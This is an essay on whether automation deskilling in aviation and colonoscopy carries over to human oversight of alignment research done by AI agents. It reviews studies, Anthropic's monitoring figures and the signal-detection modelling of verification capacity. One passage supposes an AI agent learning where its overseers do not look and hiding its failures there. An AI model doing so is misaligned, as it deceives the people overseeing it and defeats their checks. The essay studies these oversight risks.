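# Where analogies from cockpit and clinic automation fail for alignment research

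## What automation did to pilots and doctors, and the argument built on it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse after a machine takes over the work. Psychologists and engineers have studied it for decades, first in industrial plants and aircraft and more recently in hospitals. A pilot who leaves most of a flight to the autopilot gets little practice at flying, and a doctor whose software points out suspicious growths gets less practice at spotting them unaided. Several writers now cite this history as a warning about AI in general.

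The same warning can be made about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably act as intended and to find out whether they do. Researchers design training methods, test models for misbehaviour, study how models work inside and judge whether a new system is safe enough to use. They increasingly hand parts of this work to research agents, which are AI systems that carry out research steps by themselves, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and reporting results. If the people in charge could no longer tell sound alignment research from unsound, they might release a dangerous system believing that someone had checked it. How far the experience of pilots and doctors supports this fear depends partly on what automation did to them, and there is less evidence about that than the fame of these cases suggests.

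### Bainbridge's argument

The classic source is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see the human operator as slow and unreliable, so they automate everything they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

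Takeover, when a person resumes control of a task from a machine, requires skill. An experienced operator shifts a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how hard to push a control and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be no more skilled than a beginner. Worse, people take over when something has already gone wrong, and controlling a plant in an abnormal state takes more skill than running it normally.

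Knowledge also fades without use. People quickly recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on monitoring by former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have. Writers on medicine now call this never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work from which people learn it.

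Even experts in full practice face the out-of-the-loop problem, which is the difficulty of understanding and correcting a process one has only been watching. Someone who controls a process by hand keeps a current mental picture of its state and where it is heading. Bainbridge reported that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build that picture. Someone who has only been watching doesn't have it, and has no time to build it in an emergency.

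Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Bainbridge thought operators would not notice if the system had worked well for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Later researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking automation bias.

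One of the paper's arguments applies even if operators keep their skills. The designer installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, and then asked the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow the computer's rules in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to approve these decisions if it was not good enough to make them. Bainbridge called this checking an impossible task. This argument applies more directly than any other in the paper to people who review the work of a more capable AI system.

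As automation improves, failures become rarer, operators get less practice, and the failures that remain are harder to handle. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people. She reasoned from other people's studies of operators and ran no experiment of her own. She also concluded that humans can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but have trouble when they must act fast, a limit on her argument that people who quote the paper tend to leave out.

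### Pilots in a simulator

Thirty years later, Casner, Geven and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center tested the claim about skills on 16 working airline pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the whole route and guides the aircraft along it. In a full flight simulator, each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (an abandoned landing) with different parts of the automation switched off.

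The researchers distinguished hand-eye skill (scanning the instruments and moving the controls) from cognitive skill (knowing where the aircraft is without a map display, working out what comes next and recognising a failed instrument). To test whether pilots could recognise failed instruments, they introduced three faults and, without telling the pilots, disabled the system that normally warns of them.

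| Task without the usual automation | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Holding the assigned course on arrival | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Holding the assigned speed on arrival | 7 of 48 assignments |
| Holding the assigned altitude on arrival | 5 of 48 assignments |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Recognising the missed approach point | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the published missed approach heading | 6 of 16 pilots |
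| Keeping the assigned altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 pilots |

The rows count different things, since each pilot had three speed assignments on arrival but only one approach course to set. On the arrival, pilots flying by hand did not do significantly worse than when the autopilot flew. When they had to navigate with older radio equipment instead of the computer, only one of the 16 completed all three phases without an error. All but one still tuned the radios correctly, but they made mistakes when they failed to look at the chart, place themselves on it and decide what to do next. Casner told Inside Science, a science news service, that building and updating this mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

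The pilots handled the instrument faults even worse. In all but one case they said aloud that something was wrong. Yet with the faulty altimeter, five never looked at the cockpit's working altimeters, and all five drifted off their altitude. When the researchers blocked the airspeed system, 15 of the 16 pilots set off the stall warning. This fault was hard because no correct airspeed reading remained in the cockpit. Half the pilots sorted it out within two warnings, and the others took between four and thirteen.

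Every couple of minutes an experimenter also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their minds were off the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer running and 5% of the time without it. Those who drifted more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, which would account for about 30% of the differences between pilots). Casner and colleagues took this to mean that automation had freed pilots to follow the progress of the flight, and that the pilots whose skills wore away were those who spent the freed time on something else. This reading is plausible but not secure, because the study had only 16 pilots and those whose minds wandered may have been weaker navigators from the start.

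The study also had no measurements of these pilots from before they began flying automated aircraft, and no comparison group of pilots who had never used the automation. The case that automation did the damage rests on a survey of the pilots and an earlier experiment. In the survey, all 16 remembered thorough training in radio navigation, and none reported practising it since. In the experiment, published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and then stopped them flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well over the break, but their memory for procedures did not.

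Other studies found more weakness in hand-flying. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and found their performance below the standard for an airline transport licence. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or the time since flight school. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, and so few landings of any kind, which means this result reflects lack of practice more than automation itself. In the Casner result, hand-flying held up better than the thinking behind it, but these studies show that it did not hold up perfectly.

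The finding that pilots kept their motor skills but lost track of what came next is, on its face, more worrying for researchers than the reverse would be, because research depends on thinking and deciding what to do next. As for remedies, pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in training handled the three faults no better than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suspected that the training covered a few familiar failures and did not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones.

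### Endoscopists with the software switched off

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. The doctor also removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors measure their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

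*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from roughly three months before the introduction and roughly three months after. The 19 endoscopists had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

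Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it (145 of 648). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding at least one adenoma fell by about 31% (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

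Criticism came quickly, much of it from the team itself. The study is observational, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the figures. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 in periods of similar length. Busier doctors may look less carefully. Records of withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out, could have settled whether they did, but the researchers had none.

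The patients also changed. The later group contained more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but it was also slightly younger (a median of 59 against 62), which should have lowered it. Patients of 60 or over had about 3.6 times the odds of a finding. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, wrote that statistical adjustment had probably not removed all such differences. Zhou added that it is unclear from the published account whether every patient in the later group was randomised in the trial, and that detection at these centres was low to begin with, against a target of 35% in the United States. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

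Some of the study's own numbers also cast doubt on a loss of skill. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which tends to happen by chance alone when a high figure is partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find that hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Their point has limited force, because larger growths are easier to see and a doctor whose attention had slipped might miss only the small ones.

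In the supplementary analysis, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the software switched on, below the 28.4% they had found before they had it, though the gap could be chance. If the doctors had simply grown dependent on the software, using it should have brought them back to at least their old rate. The shortfall may mean that the software is weaker than it looked in trials, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

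Even if the drop was real, it is doubtful that it was deskilling in the strict sense. Three months is a short time to lose a habit of 28 years, and these doctors still did nearly half their examinations unaided during that time. The researchers guess that people who rely on such a system become less motivated, focused and responsible when it is off, which sounds more like inattention than forgetting. In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a milder reading, which they call skill reallocation. In their view, when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers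 said their study was designed to generate hypotheses.

A larger study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), however, found no decline in detection without AI. It followed a single centre for three years after detection software was installed in half of the examination rooms, and compared 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Endoscopists who had been good at finding adenomas improved even in the rooms without software, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. The study excluded novices, so it has no bearing on never-skilling.

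The patients examined without the software had more invasive cancers (1.8% against 0.7%), which suggests that the two groups differed in ways the matching had missed. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues attributed the difference to unmeasured confounding. They still saw no evidence of deskilling, but thought the studies on the question differ too much in length, population and method to support a firm conclusion either way.

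Margondai and colleagues describe the field evidence as one contested observational study, a template from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. They contrast this with research on older technologies that points in the opposite direction. In two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, pupils who used calculators got better at mathematics. Generative AI might break the pattern because it takes over composing thoughts as well as storage and arithmetic, but Margondai and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis with early and methodologically limited support. Arguments from cockpits and clinics to research therefore rest on moderately good evidence about pilots and weak evidence about doctors.

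### How much AI research AI now does

This practice is already common. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) set out measures of how much of the company's research and development AI performs and how well people oversee it. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported the headline figure, that the company's model Claude "leads" 26% of the work.

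Lü (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research and development on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, running from no AI at all to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, a person gives a broad goal, Claude does most of the work from start to finish, and people supervise, check and make the final decision. The share of work at that level rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous. In Anthropic's example, an engineer gives Claude a report of an overnight data pipeline failure and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and writes up what it did.

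The company had far more to supervise than a pilot, who watches one aeroplane. According to Lü, about 30,000 agents were running inside the company at any moment, and in August they made more than a billion decisions. Automatic monitors checked each action beforehand and blocked about 0.002% of them. Other monitors flagged about 100,000 conversations a week, and further filtering cut these to roughly 50 for a human to read.

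These figures cover all AI research and development, much of which is engineering. Safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July, or about 12% of the portion driven by AI. Anthropic also concedes that the line between collaborating and leading is partly a matter of judgement. So the 26% is not a reliable measure of the share of alignment research that AI leads.

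There are signs that AI is improving at the parts of research that involve taste. In an internal Anthropic experiment, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. OpenAI announced in early September 2026 that it had reached its milestone of an automated research "intern", and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Lü, the intern was still weakest at deciding what to do, and it needed frequent human help on tasks of more than four hours. The Decoder reported in mid-2026 that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

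### From aircraft to clinics to AI agents

*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) applies aviation's warning about automation to medicine. The group includes eye doctors and flight safety staff from Lufthansa. The paper draws on decades in which airlines learned, partly through accidents, that automation changes a pilot's responsibility without removing it. Pilots call colleagues who cannot fly without the computer's guidance "children of the magenta line", after the colour in which the display draws the route. For medicine, the paper proposes, among other things, a minimum of practice without AI, regular measurement of how doctors perform unaided, and simulations in which the AI fails. Its larger concern is that doctors who train with AI from the start may never acquire the skills that their seniors risk losing, so it suggests restricting trainees' access to AI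 tools until they reach basic competence.

Ong and colleagues write that the parallels are "not intended as a blueprint". They point out that patients vary more than aircraft of the same type and make choices of their own in a way that passengers do not. Aviation also has central, well-funded bodies to enforce its safety rules, while medicine often has a patchwork. An automatic landing system has certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it outside them. A language model has no such limits. It can sound confident when it is wrong, and the reasoning it gives may not be valid. Ong and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build comparable limits into generative AI. Their clinical example of skill loss is the Polish colonoscopy study, so the medical half of the analogy depends on that contested result.

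Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents of every kind, summarizing it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who uses an agent has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps requesting permission, until people approve without looking. As they do the underlying task less often, they lose the knowledge they need to judge the agent's work.

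The argument adds a step that has no counterpart in Bainbridge. An AI system, unlike an autopilot, can learn from its overseer's inattention. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour output that reads smoothly, which makes it even harder to stay alert. An agent that can predict what its overseer will not inspect could also confine its failures to those places.

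Mitchell and colleagues consider the reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to weigh, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because reading an explanation critically takes the same abilities that people are losing. Theirs is a position paper, and its evidence on agents is still new. Much of it comes from programmers' self-reports and early studies, such as one that recorded brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot. Margondai and colleagues call that study suggestive at most, since it had 54 participants and a published comment has documented problems in its analysis. The mechanism is credible, but nobody has yet measured how large its effect is.

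### The argument by analogy

Neither paper is specifically about alignment research, so applying them to that field requires a further argument, which is roughly this. Pilots and doctors who handed routine work to machines became worse at catching the failures that remained. Alignment researchers are handing their work to machines, so they will become worse at catching failures too, and the remedies that help pilots and doctors should help them. The argument is only as strong as the analogy, which depends on five premises.

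1. The skill at risk can be named and practised. An examiner can write down what it takes to fly an approach on raw instruments, set it as an exercise and grade the result.
2. There is a recognisable moment to take over. The autopilot disconnects or an alarm sounds, and from then on a person has control.
3. Errors show up against ground truth, meaning an independent fact that marks a judgement as right or wrong. The aircraft is at its assigned altitude or it is not, and a laboratory can tell whether a growth was an adenoma.
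4. The machine is separate from what is being judged and has no stake in the verdict. Polyp-detecting software is not part of the patient, and nothing happens to it if the doctor disagrees.
5. The supervisor watches a familiar process. The pilots in the simulator had all learned to navigate by radio, and the Polish endoscopists had thousands of examinations behind them.

Each of these premises may be false of alignment research, or true of only some of it, but a false premise does not always weaken the warning. If there is no independent fact to check errors against, researchers could lose their judgement without any measured fall in their detection rate, and the danger is larger than in a clinic. If nobody ever has to take over within seconds, the danger may be smaller, since Bainbridge concluded that people do well when they have time to think. And if the work is new to everyone, there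 may be no old skill to lose. The danger then is that researchers never learn to judge such work, and practice at the old tasks does nothing to prevent that.

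## Research has no fixed procedure, so the skill at risk is hard to name

Premise 1 is that people can name the skill at risk, practise it and test it, as they can in flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Instrument Rating* standard sets out the knowledge, risk management and flying proficiency that a candidate must show to qualify to fly by instruments alone. CFI Notebook's *Precision Approaches*, a page for flight instructors, gives the tolerances for an approach with guidance on both direction and height. Until the final part of the approach, the pilot must stay within 100 feet of the altitude, 10 degrees of the heading and 10 knots of the airspeed. The course needle may deflect no more than three-quarters of full scale.

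A cataract operation also follows a standard sequence. The surgeon makes a small cut in the eye, opens the thin capsule around the lens, breaks up and removes the clouded lens, and puts an artificial one in its place. A senior surgeon can watch a trainee and grade each step.

An alignment project rarely comes with a fixed procedure. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model hides its abilities when it recognises a test. They compare its scores on ordinary questions with its scores on questions labelled as a test, and find a gap. Then someone notices that the labelled questions are also longer, and that length alone explains half the gap. The team drops the comparison, starts studying how the model recognises tests, and has to decide again what would count as an answer. This change of direction may be the best decision anyone makes on the project, but it would count as a failure to finish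 the task under a marking scheme written on the first day.

Experienced researchers have no agreed rule for when to persist and when to change direction. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks and has supervised more than 20 papers, calls these questions "far from settled" in *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025).

This matters because showing that a skill has decayed requires measuring the same thing twice. The Polish colonoscopy team could report a drop, whatever its cause, because their profession had long agreed to count adenomas. A drill requires a part of the work that people can repeat, and an examination requires a pass mark that two examiners would apply in much the same way. A research group that cannot describe the skill it fears losing cannot show whether it has lost it.

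### Work that can be written down

Research involves many skills, some easier to describe than others. Researchers write code, design experiments, work out why a result looks odd and choose which problems to study. In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, the sociologist Zhang (2026) rates each research task on how far people can break it down into explicit steps and on how much it depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words. Running a regression scores high on explicit steps and low on tacit knowledge, while coming up with a new theory scores the reverse.

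Zhang's main point is that every stage of a project mixes mechanical steps with judgement, so it is a mistake to assign all design to people and all analysis to machines. Zhang would let AI agents run analyses and summarise literature, choose methods under supervision, and only assist in framing the research question. Theory and the sense of what matters in a field should stay with people. This is a conceptual framework for social science, illustrated with a research plugin for Claude. Zhang rated the tasks by judgement and did not test the ratings.

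If the framework is roughly right, it poses a problem for the analogy with flying. Tasks with explicit steps are easy both to automate and to test, so people will tend to hand over first the skills that a cockpit-style test could measure, and keep the ones nobody knows how to test. Zhang thinks losing routine skills would still matter, because checking a piece of work takes the same expertise as producing it. That is plausible for a subtle statistical error, but less so for a missing control group, which a careful reader can spot without having run the experiment.

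### Coding

Coding is the part of research most like a cockpit skill, because an examiner can set an exercise and check whether the program works. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could supply the complete correct code on request, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered seven concepts from the tasks and tested whether people could find errors, read code and understand the ideas behind the library.

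The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points. The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them by themselves. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic's summary describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI did better at every level of experience.

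How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers who had AI into six styles of use.

| How developers used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
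| Let it write all the code from the start | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Let it write the code, then questioned it about the result | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny and the developers chose their own styles, so the high scorers may have been more curious to begin with. Goedecke, a software engineer, notes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that about half the developers with AI spent most of their time retyping code the assistant had written, when they could have pasted it. When those developers are excluded, the AI users were 25% faster. Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task they hand over, but points out that someone who finishes more tasks might learn as much in total. Goedecke doesn't know whether this happens, and the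 trial was too short to find out.

The trial did show that researchers can define a coding skill, test it and detect a difference within about an hour. Nobody in the trial had used Trio before, so the difference was a case of never-skilling rather than the loss of an existing skill. The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so how much the developers would have remembered a month later is unknown. The pilot studies also suggest that unaided practice, as a way to maintain skills, may be hard to enforce. In one, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about a quarter did so despite an explicit warning.

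### What Anthropic's staff said about their own skills

Most of the evidence on people who already have the skills is self-reported. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. They handed over tasks that were dull, low-stakes or easy to check, and kept high-level design and decisions that required "taste", which is close to where Zhang would draw the line. But staff also began using Claude more for design. Between February and August 2025, the share of their sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that involved designing or planning code rose from 1% to 10%.

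Some staff worried that relying on Claude would weaken the coding skills they needed to supervise it, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". One security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind only someone with experience would recognise as a problem. A senior engineer felt safe because they had learned to program the hard way, but thought that someone earlier in their career would have to make a deliberate effort to keep learning. Some occasionally solved a problem without Claude to stay in practice.

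Others were not worried. One said that their engineering skills were certainly fading but could come back if needed, adding "I just don't need them anymore!" Another thought that talk of getting rusty assumes coding will one day go back to how it was before AI, and did not expect that. Both may be right about writing code. But their remarks don't address the concern of the colleague who was less worried about being unable to program alone than about being unable to supervise Claude safely, because a person can need a skill to check work long after they stop needing it to produce work.

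The staff gave these answers under their own names to an employer that sells Claude, and about half had answered a general call for volunteers. The survey also dates from August 2025, when staff were using much weaker models. Nobody tested their coding before and after. Margondai and colleagues find the same gap across software engineering, where the evidence of lost skill consists of self-reports and statistics on submitted code.

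Neither the trial nor the survey measured the skills that set research apart from programming. A developer's score on the Trio quiz or the quality of their code might not show whether they know which experiment to run or can design a decisive one.

### Designing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores the choice of experiments separately from the ability to carry them out, which nobody had a good way to do until recently. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it measures the last two by fixing the problem in advance. Its eight tasks come from AI research and development and include selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The participant, a person or an AI model, describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent then writes the program, runs it and reports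 back, so the participant's coding ability hardly counts.

Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip, and participants are compared by how much of that time they need to reach a given result. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two try each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If that attempt took 20 hours to reach a score and a model takes 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 per attempt on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

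So premise 1 is partly true of research judgement, because someone can test how well a person designs experiments when the question is fixed and the score is clear. The same result weakens the case for preserving the skill in people who only need it to produce experiments, since an AI does this better at a thirtieth of the price. But people who must decide whether the AI's experiments support its conclusions can safely lose the skill only if judging an experiment takes less skill than designing one, which TasteVal does not test.

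The AI's lead also depends on conditions that research often lacks. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance, and the experts never tried the harder version, so their performance might have dropped just as much. The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check its results.

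In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) found less evidence of good judgement when AI agents ranked their own ideas. Six models proposed 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers on language processing and ranked them before anyone ran them. Their first choices were more likely than random picks to be the experiment that a panel of AI auditors valued most. But Kanke could not show that the rankings were better than taking the first experiment each agent wrote down. The agents had plenty of worthwhile ideas, since 194 of the 415 passed as sound, valuable and new. AI models did the judging here, whereas TasteVal has an objective score, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that AI is strong at improving a score through repeated trials, but less clearly strong at telling in advance which ideas are worth trying.

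TasteVal is also a far less practical test of people's skill than a flight simulator. One attempt can take up to 120 hours. The multipliers often vary by a factor of ten or more between tasks, so a few attempts would probably not reveal a modest decline in one researcher's skill.

### Odd results and the choice of problems

The FAA's standard also requires a pilot to recognise an inaccurate or failed instrument and "take appropriate action". The standard sets no numerical threshold for appropriate action, but an examiner can still grade it because they know which fault they created. Diagnosing a failed instrument is close to the kind of thinking that had weakened most in Casner's pilots. An examiner could test researchers in the same way by hiding a bug in an experiment and seeing who finds it.

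A real anomaly is hard to interpret because at first nobody knows whether it is a bug, noise or a discovery. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar et al., 2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi to argue that an experienced researcher can recognise a curve with the wrong shape without being able to explain fully how. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Ding and Li, in which language models in simulated research extended known results but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. If AI is still weak at noticing such anomalies, people should particularly want to keep that skill, and it is one of the hardest to write down.

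Tacit knowledge can sometimes be made explicit, though. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Raccuglia and others trained a model on chemists' failed and previously unpublished attempts to make crystals. The model's suggestions for making new compounds worked better than those of experienced chemists. Some of what the chemists knew had stayed tacit because nobody had collected the failures. Bisht and colleagues write mainly about laboratory science, where a single test can take months. Alignment researchers could collect their failures more easily than most, since many of their experiments run on computers and leave records.

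Choosing problems is the part of research least like a cockpit skill. Bisht and colleagues argue that it combines importance, feasibility, a field's needs and the available resources in a way that is hard to specify formally. In *TASTE*, a separate project from TasteVal, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they talked in pairs, counting only judgements in which they were strongly confident. Some disagreements had trivial causes, such as misreading a proposal, but others were about whether a technique would work at all.

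With agreement that low, a candidate's result on an exam in choosing problems would depend heavily on who marked it. Waiting to see how the chosen problems turn out can take years, and luck affects the results. A decline might show up across a whole field before anyone could detect it in one person. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.6%. Worse judgement could produce that pattern, but Bisht and colleagues prefer the explanation that AI draws people towards subjects with plenty of data.

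### Surgery varies too, and much research is routine

This contrast may make medicine look too tidy and research too mysterious. No two patients are alike, as Ong and colleagues stress, and a surgeon who meets an unexpected complication has to change the plan. But the surgeon's aim stays fixed, while the aim of the imagined project on hidden abilities changed. Everyone in the room knows before a cataract operation that the patient should end up with a clear lens in the right place.

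The point that much research is routine is harder to dismiss. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify the solutions that their experts submitted. It classified 20% as tuning an existing recipe, 72% as combining published components, 8% as altering a component, and none as inventing one. The experts were capable and the tasks were difficult, yet a good course could teach nearly all the kinds of work they did. However, Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the question for them, so the figures have no bearing on how researchers choose one.

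Premise 1 therefore fits coding well. It also fits experimental design when someone has already set the question and the scoring method, and diagnosis when an examiner has planted the fault. It does not fit choosing a problem, or deciding halfway through that the problem was the wrong one. An AI laboratory that copied the airlines' checks would mostly be testing its staff on work that AI is already taking over, and would learn little about whether they could still recognise a well-run project aimed at the wrong question.

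## Research rarely has a moment at which a person takes over

Even researchers who kept all their skills would have to know when to use them. Pilots often know when to take over from the equipment's limits and alerts. Automatic landing has a certified crosswind limit, so a crew can tell from the wind report, before the approach, whether they must land by hand. If the automation reaches a limit in flight, a standard alert sounds or the autopilot disconnects. Pilots also have a rule for when nothing has failed but they no longer understand what the automation is doing. As Ong and colleagues describe it, they reduce the automation step by step, or switch it off completely, until they have regained manual control.

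Louw's doctoral thesis on automated driving defines a transition as the process and period in which responsibility and control pass between driver and car. The driver may start one by taking the wheel because that seems safer, or the car may start one by prompting the driver to take over because of a fault, a blocked road or severe weather. To describe a transition fully, one has to state who has control, who should get it and who started the change. Premise 2 assumes that alignment research has transitions like this.

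A clear moment for taking over does not ensure that a person is ready. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 by giving people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, to help them decide. When the system failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. Their grasp depended largely on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had passively taken in the system's results instead of working things out themselves. This out-of-the-loop problem is distinct from a loss of skill.

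In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), thirty students earned points by eliminating coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, while a computer did a varying share of the work. In half of the ten-minute trials, the students had to do everything by hand for one minute at three random moments. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found that people recovered worse from a failure if they had played no part in carrying out the task. In a 2000 lecture, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley reported that recovery was slowest when people had been able to queue up tasks on the computer in advance.

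Researchers who leave agents to run a queue of experiments overnight may lose track of the work in much the same way. But alignment researchers often lack all three of the advantages the students had. The students knew when they had control, faced the same boxes before and after, and could do the whole job by hand.

### A model of losing the checker

The most exact form of the warning comes from Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. One of them is an economist and the other works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. Verification capacity is their term for people's ability to detect a given kind of error without that checker. They measure it with a formula from signal detection theory:

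d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

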